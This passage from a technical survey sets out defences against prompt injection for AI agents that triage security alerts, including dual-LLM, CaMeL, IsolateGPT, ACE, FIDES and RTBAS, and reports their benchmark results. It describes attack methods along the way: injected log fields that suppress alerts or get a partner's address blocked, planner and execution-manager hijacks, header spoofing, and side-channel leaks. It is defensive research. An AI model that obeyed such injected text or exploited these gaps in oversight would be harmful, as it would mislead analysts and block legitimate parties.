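### The web-server alert under a fixed plan

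An alert contains text from the attacker, so the planner may read only part of it. The SIEM can give the planner the rule's name, the time, the server's name and the connecting address, and withhold the requested page and the browser name. From these fields and the SOC's standing instructions, the planner might commit to four steps:

1. search the server's logs for the address
2. look the address up in threat intelligence
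3. write an assessment
4. open a ticket that contains the assessment

The hostile browser name arrives with the search results. It cannot make the supervisor block the payment provider or isolate the server, because the plan contains neither call and the software that runs the plan rejects any call outside it. It can still influence the assessment, so an analyst may open a ticket that describes an SQL injection as an authorised scan.

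This plan never blocks anyone. A designer who wants automatic blocking has to put the block into the plan before anyone knows whether the evidence supports it. The plan can make the block conditional on the assessment, but then the attacker can influence the condition, for example by trying to make the logs look harmless so that the block never happens. The attacker cannot choose which address is blocked if the plan takes the address from the field that the server filled in.

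For common alerts, the planner may produce the same plan every time. The security team can then review that plan once and store it as an ordinary program, so those alerts no longer need the planner.

### Separating the planner from the reader

In plan-then-execute, the same model can write the plan and later read the logs, and its output goes straight into the remaining calls. The dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, gives these jobs to different models. The planner takes instructions and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools and returns only data.

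An orchestrator, which is ordinary software with no language model in it, sits between the planner and the quarantined model. When the quarantined model extracts an email address, for example, the orchestrator stores the address under a name such as `$VAR` and gives the planner only the name. The planner can request an email to `$VAR`, and the orchestrator fills in the address when it makes the call. The planner can also receive an answer directly if a program has checked that the answer has a safe form, such as yes or no.

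For the web-server alert, the planner requests a log search and receives the name `$LOGS`. It has the quarantined model check whether any request in `$LOGS` succeeded and answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear". It also has the quarantined model list any other addresses in the logs, which the orchestrator stores as `$ADDRESSES`. The planner can send `$ADDRESSES` to the threat-intelligence lookup without reading them. If the browser name contains an instruction to isolate the server, the quarantined model has no tool to carry it out, and the instruction never reaches the planner.

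The attacker can still make the quarantined model answer "no" or include the payment provider in the list. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes the same limit in a formal model of agents, where an injection into a dual-LLM agent can only corrupt an answer. But a corrupted answer may be enough. If the planner blocks everything in `$ADDRESSES`, the attacker can get the payment provider blocked without changing the plan, and if the planner closes the alert whenever the answer is "no", the attacker can suppress the alert.

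False claims can still mislead the quarantined model even if it can only choose from a short list of permitted answers, as they misled GPT-4o-mini in Pandey and Bhujang's test of fixed outputs. A newer model would probably do better, but the architecture doesn't improve the model's judgement.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a code-then-execute design that also checks where each value came from. A planner turns the user's request into a program, a quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text, and an interpreter runs the program. For the web-server alert, the program might look like this:

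```
lines  = search_logs(server="web-03", address=alert.address)
answer = ask_quarantined("Did any request succeed?", lines)
open_ticket(server="web-03", summary=answer)
block(alert.address)
```

The interpreter attaches a record, called a capability, to every value. The capability lists the value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such policy for a banking tool. The tool may transfer money only if the recipient's name came from the user alone and the recipient is allowed to see every detail of the transfer.

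A SOC could set a policy that `block` accepts only an address the server itself recorded. The program above would pass, but one that took the address from the quarantined model's output would fail, because that output derives from text the visitor wrote. The policy would prevent the attack on the payment provider that the plain dual-LLM design allows. This protection depends on the interpreter carrying the records correctly through every step, which the next section covers.

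CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. No injection succeeded within its threat model. The tests used OpenAI's o3, and CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. If AIDA's cost of 11 cents an alert rose by a similar multiple, 10,000 alerts would cost about $3,000 instead of $1,100. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, took the CaMeL figures from its developers and did not repeat the test.

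The developers also showed that CaMeL has side channels, which let secrets escape without passing through the values that the policy checks. They demonstrated one leak through an indirect dependency and another through an error that the attacker triggers. They also discussed a leak through timing, which their implementation mitigates. An indirect dependency can leak a secret if, for example, a program queries an outside lookup service only when a log contains a certain customer's name. Even if the query doesn't mention the customer, anyone who runs the service and knows the program can tell from the query that the name was in the log.

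Checking the records can also stop legitimate work. In one of Dongol's proofs, a dual-LLM agent without such tags leaks a secret. The tagged version is secure, but it blocks even the honest reply. If the plan branches on a tagged answer, the agent leaks again.

CaMeL does not aim to prevent misleading text, such as a false summary produced from a poisoned document. In the program above, the attacker can therefore still choose what the analyst reads in the ticket's summary.

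### Isolating the tools from each other

The designs so far assume that a tool's supplier is honest, even if the tool returns hostile text. In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) consider assistants that run apps from outside developers. An ordinary assistant loads all its apps' descriptions and data into one context, where a malicious app can steal another app's data or change how the model uses that app. The paper assumes an attacker who can publish a malicious app, trick a user into installing it, or feed hostile content to an honest app.

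IsolateGPT gives each app its own language model in an isolated environment, called a spoke. A central hub receives the user's request, decides which apps to use and carries all messages between the spokes. Apps can work together only through defined messages and with the user's permission. In a SOC, each spoke might hold one supplier's threat-intelligence tool, so a compromised supplier could not read the log search results.

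Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with an unprotected version of the same assistant. IsolateGPT provided the same functionality on a set of benchmarks, and its overhead was under 30% for 75.73% of queries. It also stopped the attacks they tested, in which one app tried to steal another's data or alter its behaviour.

However, the hub also reads text from the apps. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) points out that the hub's planner chooses apps by reading descriptions written by their developers. The planner passes a list of useful apps to an execution manager, which has its own language model. The manager calls one app at a time and reads its output before choosing the next, so the plan is not fixed before the apps run.

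They built three attacks on these weaknesses. In each, a user requests a taxi fare from an honest app, MetroHail, and a malicious one, QuickRide.

- In Planner Manipulation, QuickRide's description contains an instruction to leave MetroHail out of the plan. The user sees only QuickRide's fare.
- In Execution Manager Hijack, QuickRide's output contains an instruction to report an inflated fare for MetroHail, and the manager does so.
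- In Execution Flow Disruption, QuickRide's output claims that all the fare apps are compromised and serve illegal activities. The manager stops before it runs MetroHail and reports a technical problem.

Li and colleagues illustrate each attack with one example and give no success rates, so it is unclear how reliable the attacks are. The weakness doesn't depend on an attack's exact wording, though, because the hub's models read whatever the apps supply. Execution Flow Disruption should worry a SOC most, because an intruder could end an investigation by having a threat-intelligence tool return a message saying that the other tools were compromised.

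### ACE's two-stage planning

Li and colleagues designed ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) to replace this design. They assume an attacker who controls one or more installed apps. Under the weak threat model, the attacker controls what the apps do and return, but not their descriptions or input formats. Under the strong threat model, the attacker controls all of these. Li and colleagues assume that the user's query is trustworthy, and they exclude side channels and attacks in which an app breaks out of its container, the isolated environment it runs in.

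The abstract planner receives only the user's query. It has no information about which apps are on the system, so it invents the apps it needs, giving each a name, a description, and types for its inputs and output. To summarise a file, it might invent a `DocumentLoader` and a `TextSummarizer`. It then uses a restricted form of Python to write a program that calls these apps. The program may contain if-statements and simple loops. Nothing that happens later can change it.

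The concrete planner then finds real apps to fill these roles. It discards apps whose descriptions differ too much from the invented ones. A language model then compares the remaining apps with the roles, one pair at a time, and writes code to convert between their formats. Because each pair is handled separately, an instruction in QuickRide's description cannot affect the decision about MetroHail. If several apps fit, ACE prefers a plan whose permissions are a strict subset of another plan's, such as one that needs only file access over one that needs files and the network.

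A static check examines the whole program for leaks before any of it runs. The user labels the sensitivity of the query, and each app is cleared for certain kinds of data. The check rejects a program that loads bank details and passes them to an email app cleared only for personal data. It also catches leaks that take several steps, such as a loop that sends a variable over the network and then loads bank details into it, which would send the details on the second pass. If the user forgets to label a source, the check will not detect data leaking from it.

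The executor then runs each app in its own container with only the permissions the app needs. An orchestrator carries all messages, checks that each output has the declared type and stops apps that use too many resources.

#### What the tests found

Li and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases in which the user's app returns text that tries to trigger one of the attacker's apps. The attacker aims to steal data in 544 cases and to harm the user directly in the other 510. ACE never ran any of the attacker's apps, with any combination of models. It also stopped all three attacks on IsolateGPT.

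The perfect score follows almost directly from ACE's design, which never puts an app's output into a language model's context, so the injected text never reaches a model that could obey it. The test shows that the software does what its developers intended. Better wording would not help the attacker, but a different goal might, because the test counts only whether one of the attacker's apps ran. An app that returns a false fare of the right type would pass.

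Utility was lower. The best combination used GPT-4o as the abstract planner and o3-mini as the concrete planner.

| Models | Right app found | Ran without error, if found | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3-mini | 82.1% | 91.7% | 75.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B for both | 79.5% | 85.3% | 67.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet for both | 81.3% | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o for both | 55.3% | 85.4% | 47.2% |

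Many failures come from planning without knowing which tools exist. Given the query "Find my future flight", the abstract planner invented an app that searches for flights by route and date. The installed app searched for existing reservations, so the concrete planner rejected the match and the task failed. In another case, the apps matched, but the conversion code looked for a file's size in the wrong place.

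A SOC can largely avoid this drawback because it has perhaps a dozen tools, and its staff can review every tool description and pin its version. This puts the SOC in the weak threat model, where the planner can safely read the descriptions and plan with the real tools. Hiding the tools makes more sense when users install apps that nobody has reviewed.

Two-stage planning also leaves a malicious app some influence. The model that matches apps to roles still reads their descriptions, so a description can exaggerate an app's suitability, though it cannot exclude a rival. Developers declare the permissions their apps need, so an app that declares very few may be chosen over its rivals.

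The ban on models reading outputs is also awkward for a SOC, where someone has to interpret the logs. A model running as an isolated app could do this and return a typed verdict, but an attacker could then try to falsify that verdict.

### False values inside a fixed plan

All these designs control which calls the system makes, but untrusted data still supplies some of the values in those calls. Xiang and colleagues show how this can defeat a policy that looks strict. In their example, a user tells an agent to pay Joe back for flowers from a certain shop, and the agent looks up the price on the web. A hostile page states a much higher price. CaMeL's policy for transfers restricts the source of the recipient's name but not the source of the amount, so it allows the inflated payment.

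Requiring the amount to come from the user as well would fix this, but it would also prevent the agent from doing the task, because the user didn't know the price. Even without that requirement, the policy is too strict for some tasks. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the policy blocks the legitimate payment because the recipient's details come from the bill.

A designer should therefore check each value in each important call, and ask who could have written it. The values for the web-server alert differ a lot in this respect:

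| Value in the plan | Source | What an injection can change |
|---|---|---|
| Server to isolate | Server name from the SIEM | Nothing, while the SIEM is sound |
| Address to block | Field that the server fills in | Nothing, while the server is sound |
| Further addresses to search for | Quarantined model's reading of the logs | Which addresses the system investigates |
| Summary in the ticket | Quarantined model's reading of the logs | Anything in the text |
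| Decision to close the alert | Quarantined model's verdict | The decision itself |

The values in the top two rows are well protected because no model produces them. The decision to close lacks this protection because it depends on what the logs mean. However, a designer can use a program instead of a model to answer some of the questions that lead to that decision. For instance, a web server records a status code for each request, which shows whether the server returned an error. A program can read that code directly, so the attacker's browser name has no effect on the result.

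### Investigations that change direction

Fixed plans also conflict with how analysts investigate. Suppose the logs show that the attacker uploaded an unfamiliar file to the web server. An analyst would look for the program that ran it, discover that the program contacted a second outside address, and search the other servers for that address. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so nobody could have planned the whole sequence when the alert arrived.

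Xiang and colleagues argue that replanning is often necessary for this reason. In one of their examples, an agent investigates why a service keeps crashing. Its initial permissions let it read the source code and run tests, but it finds that the crash happens only in production and that the evidence is in a log file it may not read. It cannot tell which other files matter until it reads that log. Harmless faults can also break a fixed plan. If a billing system retires a web address that the plan uses, the agent will keep calling it and fail in the same way every time.

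Their argument covers general-purpose agents but not agents with predefined workflows. Much tier-1 triage may fit a predefined workflow, because the same few searches settle most alerts. Deeper investigations after an escalation fit much less well.

Passing values by name gives a fixed plan some flexibility. The planner can write a program that extracts outside addresses from the logs, searches the other servers for each one, and repeats this up to five times. The second address then reaches the search tool although the planner never saw it. If the investigation needs a kind of step that the planner did not include in the program, the system has to stop and hand the case to an analyst.

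The planner can also add branches for different results, but the number of branches grows quickly in an unpredictable environment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for a version of CaMeL that operates a desktop computer averaged 213 lines, 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches. Plans for AgentDojo averaged 52 lines, 4.9 calls and 3.7 branches. An investigation differs from desktop work, but both require the agent to respond to whatever it finds.

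An attacker can also exploit the branches in a plan. In the desktop plans, a language model's answer decided 24.2 of the 39.7 branches on average. An attacker whose text can change those answers can choose among routes that the planner wrote in advance, a risk that Xiang and colleagues also warn about. If one branch blocks an address and another closes the alert, the attacker can pick the one he wants, though he cannot add a third.

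Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy, according to a count that Xiang and colleagues take from the paper on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. CaMeL's 77% on AgentDojo is therefore a poor measure of how well it handles such changes. They are common in security investigations, where CaMeL would probably fall further behind an undefended agent than the 7 percentage points measured on AgentDojo.

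### Letting a model judge narrow questions

Xiang and colleagues accept that replanning lets untrusted data influence the plan, and that ordinary code often cannot distinguish a sensible change from a malicious one. In the billing example, a program can detect that the agent is trying to call a new web address, but it cannot easily determine whether that address serves the user's task or adds a risky source of data. A language model may be able to judge this, but an attacker can manipulate a model that reads text the attacker wrote.

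One design limits both the model's input and its decisions. The system converts the results of each step into a structured record and drafts a specific change to the plan. A judging model receives the record and the proposed change, but none of the raw text, and decides only whether the change is acceptable. The design gives no complete formal guarantee. It aims to make simple attacks fail and to make successful ones take much more effort.

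In the web-server case, the proposed change might be to search all other servers for an address that the quarantined model found in the logs. The judge would see the original alert's rule name, the steps so far, the new search, and the fact that the address came from an untrusted log. It would decide only whether the search belongs in this investigation.

A fixed rule could handle many of these decisions. The SOC could let the system add any search of internal logs but never a block or an isolation. Xiang and colleagues prefer rules wherever rules are enough. Searches sent to outside services need more care, because the query itself can leak data.

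Structured records are the weak point because an attacker can write sentences in fields like file paths, command lines and usernames. Canale's simulated attackers put their cover stories in such fields. The judge should therefore receive only values with a narrow format, such as addresses, times, counts and file fingerprints. Even then, the attacker can choose values that make a harmful change look reasonable.

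Xiang and colleagues also suggest two ways to control what a tool returns. In one, the model must first repeat any instructions it intends to follow. A program traces each instruction to its source and blocks those from untrusted sources, or asks the user about them. This could catch a log line containing an instruction for the supervisor to close an alert. It would miss a cover story, which contains no instruction, and if the program works by matching text, it could also miss an instruction the model has paraphrased.

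In the other, a model writes a small checking program for each step before the results arrive. To find a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only a number from the right cell of the right table and ignore all the prose on the page. It would still accept a false number in that cell. This approach would suit many questions about logs, because logs are already divided into fields.

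*Architecting Secure AI Agents* is a position paper without experiments, so it does not show how well a restricted judge resists an adaptive attacker. A designer who uses such a judge should count it as part of the trusted base for any action it can approve. A wrong decision wastes time or reveals a little information if the judge can approve only searches, but if it can approve blocks, the design again depends on a model resisting manipulation.

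### Use in products

It is unclear how many commercial products use these designs, in security operations or elsewhere. Wu and colleagues released IsolateGPT's source code and worked with LlamaIndex, which provides a framework for building language-model applications, to offer it as an add-on package. The package lets developers try IsolateGPT without building it themselves, but it is not evidence that any SOC relies on it.

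Having to convert existing agents probably slows adoption. In their 2026 comparison, Narisetty and colleagues say that the dual-LLM pattern requires rebuilding the agent and that CaMeL requires rewriting it. Progent and FORGE, which check tool calls from outside, can work with an existing agent unchanged. Narisetty and colleagues also mention a deployed form of FIDES, a related design that labels data, and warn that this form treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

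Buyers may not be able to tell from a product's description which design it uses, because "planner" and "isolated agents" can describe both IsolateGPT's hub and CaMeL. They can ask the vendor which models receive raw log text, which tools those models can call, and what those models can return to the planner. If the model that chooses the next step also reads the logs, the plan is not fixed.

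## Tracking where data came from and restricting where it may go

A fixed plan stops a log line from adding a tool call, but many investigations need a supervisor that reads results before deciding what to do next. Information-flow control can protect such a supervisor because it does not require a fixed plan. The software around the model labels each piece of data, keeps the labels attached as programs and models combine the data, and checks them before an action. CaMeL does this for the values inside a fixed program, and other designs extend it to the text a model reads before choosing a tool call.

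### Two labels and the rule for combining them

Each piece of data carries the trust label from the threat model and a secrecy label that records who may read it. In the simplest version, data are either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. Anything derived from several inputs is untrusted if any input was untrusted, and secret if any input was secret.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also describe a finer version that uses sets of people. If *z* is derived from *x* and *y*, then:

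- writers(*z*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose the supervisor writes an assessment from a firewall record and a note in a public threat-intelligence feed. Each source has a label that records who could have written it and who may read it. Only the firewall could have written the record, and only SOC staff may read it. Any contributor to the feed could have written the note, and anyone may read it. The assessment takes the more restrictive value of each property, so its label records that any contributor could have influenced it and that only SOC staff may read it. Labels ordered by restrictiveness form a lattice, and the assessment's label is the join of the two source labels, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

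A language model's outputs can't be traced to particular inputs, as an ordinary program's can, so each output is treated as depending on everything in the model's context. Once a supervisor has read a single browser name supplied by an attacker, all its later tool calls count as untrusted, including those it would have made anyway.

### The check before an action

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows a tool call with serious consequences only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. The second allows a call to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

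The first policy decides what the web-server supervisor may do with its blocking tool:

| How the call came about | Decision | Address | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor saw only the rule name and the address the server recorded | Trusted | Trusted | Allowed |
| The supervisor read the browser name, then chose to block the recorded address | Untrusted | Trusted | Refused |
| A plan written in advance blocks whatever address appears in a field the visitor wrote | Trusted | Untrusted | Refused |

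The third row shows the attack on the payment provider. An attacker writes the provider's address in a log field, and the check blocks that address from being passed to the firewall. The supervisor can still search internal logs for the address or put it in a ticket, because the policy for those tools can allow untrusted values.

The second policy applies to the threat-intelligence lookup, which sends its query to an outside company. The query can include the connecting address if the SOC has listed the company as a permitted reader of that address. It should not include the username from a failed login, because people sometimes type their password into the username field.

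On its own, the secrecy check only stops an injection from sending data to anyone who was not already allowed to read it, so the injection can still trigger calls.

### How quickly everything becomes untrusted

Costa and colleagues measured how many tasks an ordinary agent completes when it has to obey these rules. They used GPT-4o on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, without attacks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with FIDES, their own design, in the last row.

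| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The ordinary agent can no longer complete most of its Slack and banking tasks because it reads a message or a file early on and is then barred from taking any consequential action. It can still complete all the travel tasks it could before, where many tools require only the secrecy check and the tasks never violate it.

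This problem is called label creep. It would probably be worse in a SOC, where almost every log search returns text that outsiders wrote. The published designs differ mainly in how they contain it.

### Filtering what the planner reads

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) proposes f-secure, a design that keeps untrusted text away from the planner. (This Wu is not the lead author of IsolateGPT.) F-secure tracks whether data is trusted, but not whether it is secret. The planner writes one step at a time in a fixed format and refers to earlier results by number. A rule-based executor runs each step by calling a tool or a separate model. Before the planner writes the next step, a security monitor passes it only the trusted parts of the results.

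In one example, a user asks an agent to read the emails about budgets and notify a manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search returns two emails from colleagues and one from an attacker. The monitor passes on only the colleagues' emails, so the planner can see a budget of $1,024 and send the notification. The plan can therefore depend on results, as long as they are trusted. A web-server supervisor built this way could read the firewall's records and use them to choose its next search, but it could never read the requested page.

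The labels come from a configuration the system loads when a user logs in. Data from the user and the system's own components count as trusted, and everything else is untrusted unless the user's configuration lists its source as trusted. The attacker can write anything in an untrusted source but cannot change the request, the tools or the configuration.

The threat model excludes attacks on the models that process untrusted text. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses to summarise a web page because the page contains an instruction not to. Suppression in a SOC is the same kind of attack, so the threat model does not cover it.

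No attack in InjecAgent, the benchmark that Li and colleagues used for ACE, succeeded against f-secure with any of four models. Without f-secure, success rates ranged from 1.1% to 67.4%, depending on the model and on how forcefully the injections were worded. The testers had labelled every tool output untrusted, so the planner never saw an injection and a success rate of zero was almost guaranteed.

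In separate tool-use tests of utility, f-secure with GPT-4 Turbo matched the undefended agent on two tests and scored 95.2% against its 90.5% on the third. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the score fell from 80% to 60% on a test with many tools. The security checks took under a thousandth of a second per step. These results are encouraging about the defence's overhead, but they don't show how well a planner works when most of its evidence is withheld, as it would be in a SOC.

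### Hiding only what would change the label

FIDES lets the planner decide whether to read untrusted text, but this involves a trade-off. FIDES labels each field of a tool's result separately. If a field is less trusted than the planner's context, the system stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For the web-server alert, the planner would see the rule name, the time, the server and the connecting address, with variable names in place of the requested page and the browser name.

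As in the dual-LLM pattern, the planner can pass a placeholder to another tool or ask a quarantined model a restricted question about the variable it stands for. FIDES also lets the planner read the variable, which makes the planner's context untrusted and rules out any later block.

FIDES labels also record the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, a choice from a short list carries a little more, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy can therefore allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block an untrusted sentence. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an agent checks whether an email requests a meeting. The planner receives only the yes or no, and a second quarantined query extracts the date and participants and passes them directly to the calendar tool.

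In the threat model, the user, the models, the system prompt and the tool descriptions are trusted. The attacker can alter data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some calls. Developers wrap each tool in code that labels data as the tool reads it. An ordinary program performs the check without using a model.

In the AgentDojo tests, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and none with the checks on. Hiding text in variables was not enough by itself, because the planner sometimes opened a variable and followed the instructions it read there.

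The attacks were a fixed set, and the count of zero successful attacks comes from a manual review. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES with checks. The reviewers discounted cases that the benchmark had misjudged, actions that the policy permitted, and attacks that changed only text without altering the agent's actions or leaking data. A SOC would have to count these text-only attacks as successes.

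Averaged over the four groups of tasks, FIDES completed about 50%, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with checks and 84% for the ordinary agent without them. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, mostly because o1 used the variables more competently. Many of the remaining failures were by design. For example, some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

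The version of FIDES in these tests did not enforce restricted answers, because few AgentDojo tasks needed them. The results therefore provide little evidence about restricted answers, the feature a SOC would use most.

### Letting a model decide which text mattered

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that a model's next tool call usually depends on only part of what it has read. Before each call, a screener selects the relevant parts of the conversation and RTBAS masks the rest, so the call takes its labels only from what remains. If a supervisor read a hostile log line ten steps ago and is now handling an unrelated server, the old line need not affect the new call's labels.

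RTBAS tracks both the trustworthiness and the secrecy of data. It assumes an attacker who plants text in data that an uncompromised tool fetches, such as the description of a payment. It also covers accidental leaks, in which a model reveals private data without being attacked. If a tool call fails RTBAS's check, the user decides whether to allow it.

One screener is a second language model that judges which passages are relevant. The other is a neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how much each part of the input affected the output. In a study of 3,424 pairs of inputs and tool calls, 74% to 86% of the scores for irrelevant text were below 0.2. For relevant text, 14% of the scores were below 0.2 when GPT-4o ran the agent, and 44% were when Claude did. The scores help distinguish relevant text from irrelevant text, but no simple cut-off would separate the two.

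If the screener drops a passage by mistake, masking hides it from the model, so leaving out its label is correct. But the screener reads hostile text, and what it selects affects the decision. An attacker who could steer the screener might make it mask the one log line that shows a successful break-in, and the supervisor's next decision could then look trusted.

Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS stopped every AgentDojo attack that broke its policies and lost less than 2% utility during attacks. In all but one task in their tests of accidental leaks, it ran the same calls without asking the user that an ideal checker would have. These are the best utility figures among these designs, but the check relies partly on a model, and AgentDojo's attacks do not adapt to the defence. Xiang and colleagues criticise another system, AgentArmor, for tracking data flow with a model that reads raw text,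 and the same objection applies to RTBAS's judging model.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) presents PFI, which is designed to stop attackers from using an agent's powers to do things they could not do themselves. PFI isolates agents from each other, processes untrusted data separately and adds guardrails against privilege escalation. It replaces untrusted tool output with placeholders before the acting model reads it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe PFI as a form of the dual-LLM pattern that asks the user to authorise the use of untrusted data in tool calls and planning decisions.

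Kim and colleagues report that PFI mitigates these attacks and preserves utility. Xiang and colleagues are less sure about utility, because models can struggle to act on results full of placeholders and some tasks need the hidden information. Both concerns apply to log analysis, where placeholders would replace most of what the analyst wants the supervisor to read.

### Leaks through choices

Labels follow a value easily when a program copies it. They are easier to lose when the value decides what happens next, which is called an implicit flow. Consider this fragment of a plan:

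```
verdict = ask_quarantined("Was this scan authorised?", lines)
if verdict == "yes":
    close(alert.id)
```

The only argument to `close` is `alert.id`, which is trusted because the SIEM assigned it. A check on the arguments alone would approve the call, even though the attacker's text determined whether the call was made. FIDES also labels the planner's decision to make the call. Once the planner has read the verdict, that decision is untrusted, and a strict policy blocks the call.

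The f-secure paper proves that untrusted data cannot affect the planner's steps, but Costa and colleagues say that the practical version lets implicit flows taint plans. Its retry rule may be one route, since the planner writes a new step when one fails, and hostile data can sometimes cause the failure.

It is even harder to prevent untrusted text from making the supervisor do nothing. The check runs only when the supervisor requests an action, so it does not run if the supervisor never requests a block. Labelling the data cannot fix this, but the designer can choose safe defaults, such as leaving every alert open until a trusted decision closes it, or sending an alert to an analyst if the supervisor has taken no action within ten minutes.

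A supervisor's choices can also reveal secrets. Suppose a SOC keeps a secret list of addresses that it watches without blocking. If the supervisor blocks all other attackers within a minute, an attacker who stays connected for an hour can guess that his address is on the list, even though none of the blocking calls contained anything secret.

FIDES's guarantee, explicit secrecy, does not cover this. It means that for any given sequence of steps, the results an attacker can observe do not depend on secret values, though the choice of sequence may. Covering that choice too would require a stronger property, noninterference. Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive, because an agent that might have read a secret could then make hardly any calls with publicly visible effects. A SOC would have the same problem, since an attacker notices when the firewall blocks him.

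Each visible yes-or-no choice reveals at most one bit, so twenty such choices can together distinguish about a million possibilities. The same arithmetic applies to restricted answers from a quarantined model. Combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so the label doesn't record how many answers the planner has received. A designer who relies on restricted answers should limit their number separately.

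### When the first label is wrong

All later labels depend on the first ones, so if a wrapper marks a hostile field as trusted, the error will carry through to the firewall. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats the tracing of each input to its source as an oracle, an ideal function that a real defence can only approximate. Narisetty and colleagues place this tracing in the trusted base, find it under-specified in every system they surveyed, and expect deployments to fail at this step.

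The published tests do not measure this risk. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. That is a sensible way to test the checks, but it means the labels matched the attacks by design. A SOC has to label fields without knowing in advance which ones attackers will target.

The visitor's address in a web-server log is easy to mislabel. Many companies put a load balancer, a machine that shares traffic among several servers, in front of their website, so the web server sees every request as coming from the load balancer. To preserve the visitor's address, the load balancer adds it to a header called X-Forwarded-For. However, a visitor can send his own X-Forwarded-For header containing any address, and the load balancer may append the real one after it. Software that reads the first address in the list will then record the address the attacker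 chose in a field called "client address". If the wrapper trusts that field, the payment provider is exposed again.

An attacker may also be able to influence an agent through a field labelled as trusted. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's subject line but showed the amount, which was labelled as trusted. The agent judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password without reading the subject line. Costa and colleagues note that this broke no policy. But if outsiders can send payments to the account, they can choose the amount, and so might be able to trigger the password change.

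The amount was trusted in the sense that it could not contain an instruction, but an outsider could still have chosen it. Wu and colleagues distinguish these two risks in the f-secure paper and deal only with instructions. A SOC must deal with both because of cover stories, so a designer labelling a field should also ask whether an outsider could have chosen its value.

Labels can also be lost in storage. Some SIEMs join the fields of an event into one line of text, which mixes the server's timestamp with the browser name supplied by the visitor, so the whole line has to be treated as untrusted. Labelling data by who sent it is also unreliable. If f-secure's configuration trusts email from colleagues, a hostile message forwarded by a colleague will be labelled as trusted.

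The system should treat unlabelled data as untrusted by default, unlike the deployed form of FIDES that Narisetty and colleagues warn about. A forgotten label will then cause the system to refuse a block, which somebody will notice, rather than carry out a wrongful one.

### Endorsement

Under these rules alone, a supervisor that had read the logs could never act on them. The usual remedy is endorsement, an authorised decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. The equivalent for secrecy is declassification, such as authorising the threat-intelligence provider to see connecting addresses.

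Kolluri and colleagues developed Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES that can ask the user to endorse a variable when the agent opens it. In their example, an email lists ten tasks, each of which needs a consequential tool call. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls, and the agent then carries out all ten.

In AgentDojo tests without attacks, using OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 human decisions over all the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 36.8. Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES completed 75.7%. These counts are based on a human who always agrees. An endorsement also grants more than an approval does. If a user endorses an email containing ten tasks and overlooks an eleventh, hostile one, the agent could carry that out too. An analyst cannot sensibly endorse a thousand log lines after a glance at them. Prudentia does not let users declassify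 whole documents, because whether to release private data depends too much on the situation.

Endorsement by restricted answer suits a SOC less well than an office assistant. A yes-or-no answer cannot carry an instruction to email a password to a stranger. In a SOC, though, an attacker can get an alert closed just by manipulating the yes-or-no answer to whether the activity was harmless.

Costa and colleagues also mention systems that upgrade a document's label after an injection classifier has passed it, and they warn that this can weaken the guarantee. A SOC that did this would again depend on filters.

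A program that compares untrusted data with trusted records is usually a better endorser. Suppose the supervisor finds an address in an X-Forwarded-For header and wants to block it. A good rule would endorse the address only if the load balancer's own connection records show that it sent the requests that raised the alert, and only if it is not on the partner list. Checking only that the address appears somewhere in those records would be too weak, because an attacker can write any address in the header, including that of the payment provider, which connects to the company every day.

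The rules for the web-server supervisor might look like this:

| Action | What the rule accepts | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Search internal logs | Any correctly formed address | Waste searches |
| Open a ticket | Any text, displayed as untrusted | Mislead the analyst who reads it |
| Block an address for one hour | An address that trusted records tie to the alert and that is not on the partner list | Attack through a shared gateway, so that the block affects other customers |
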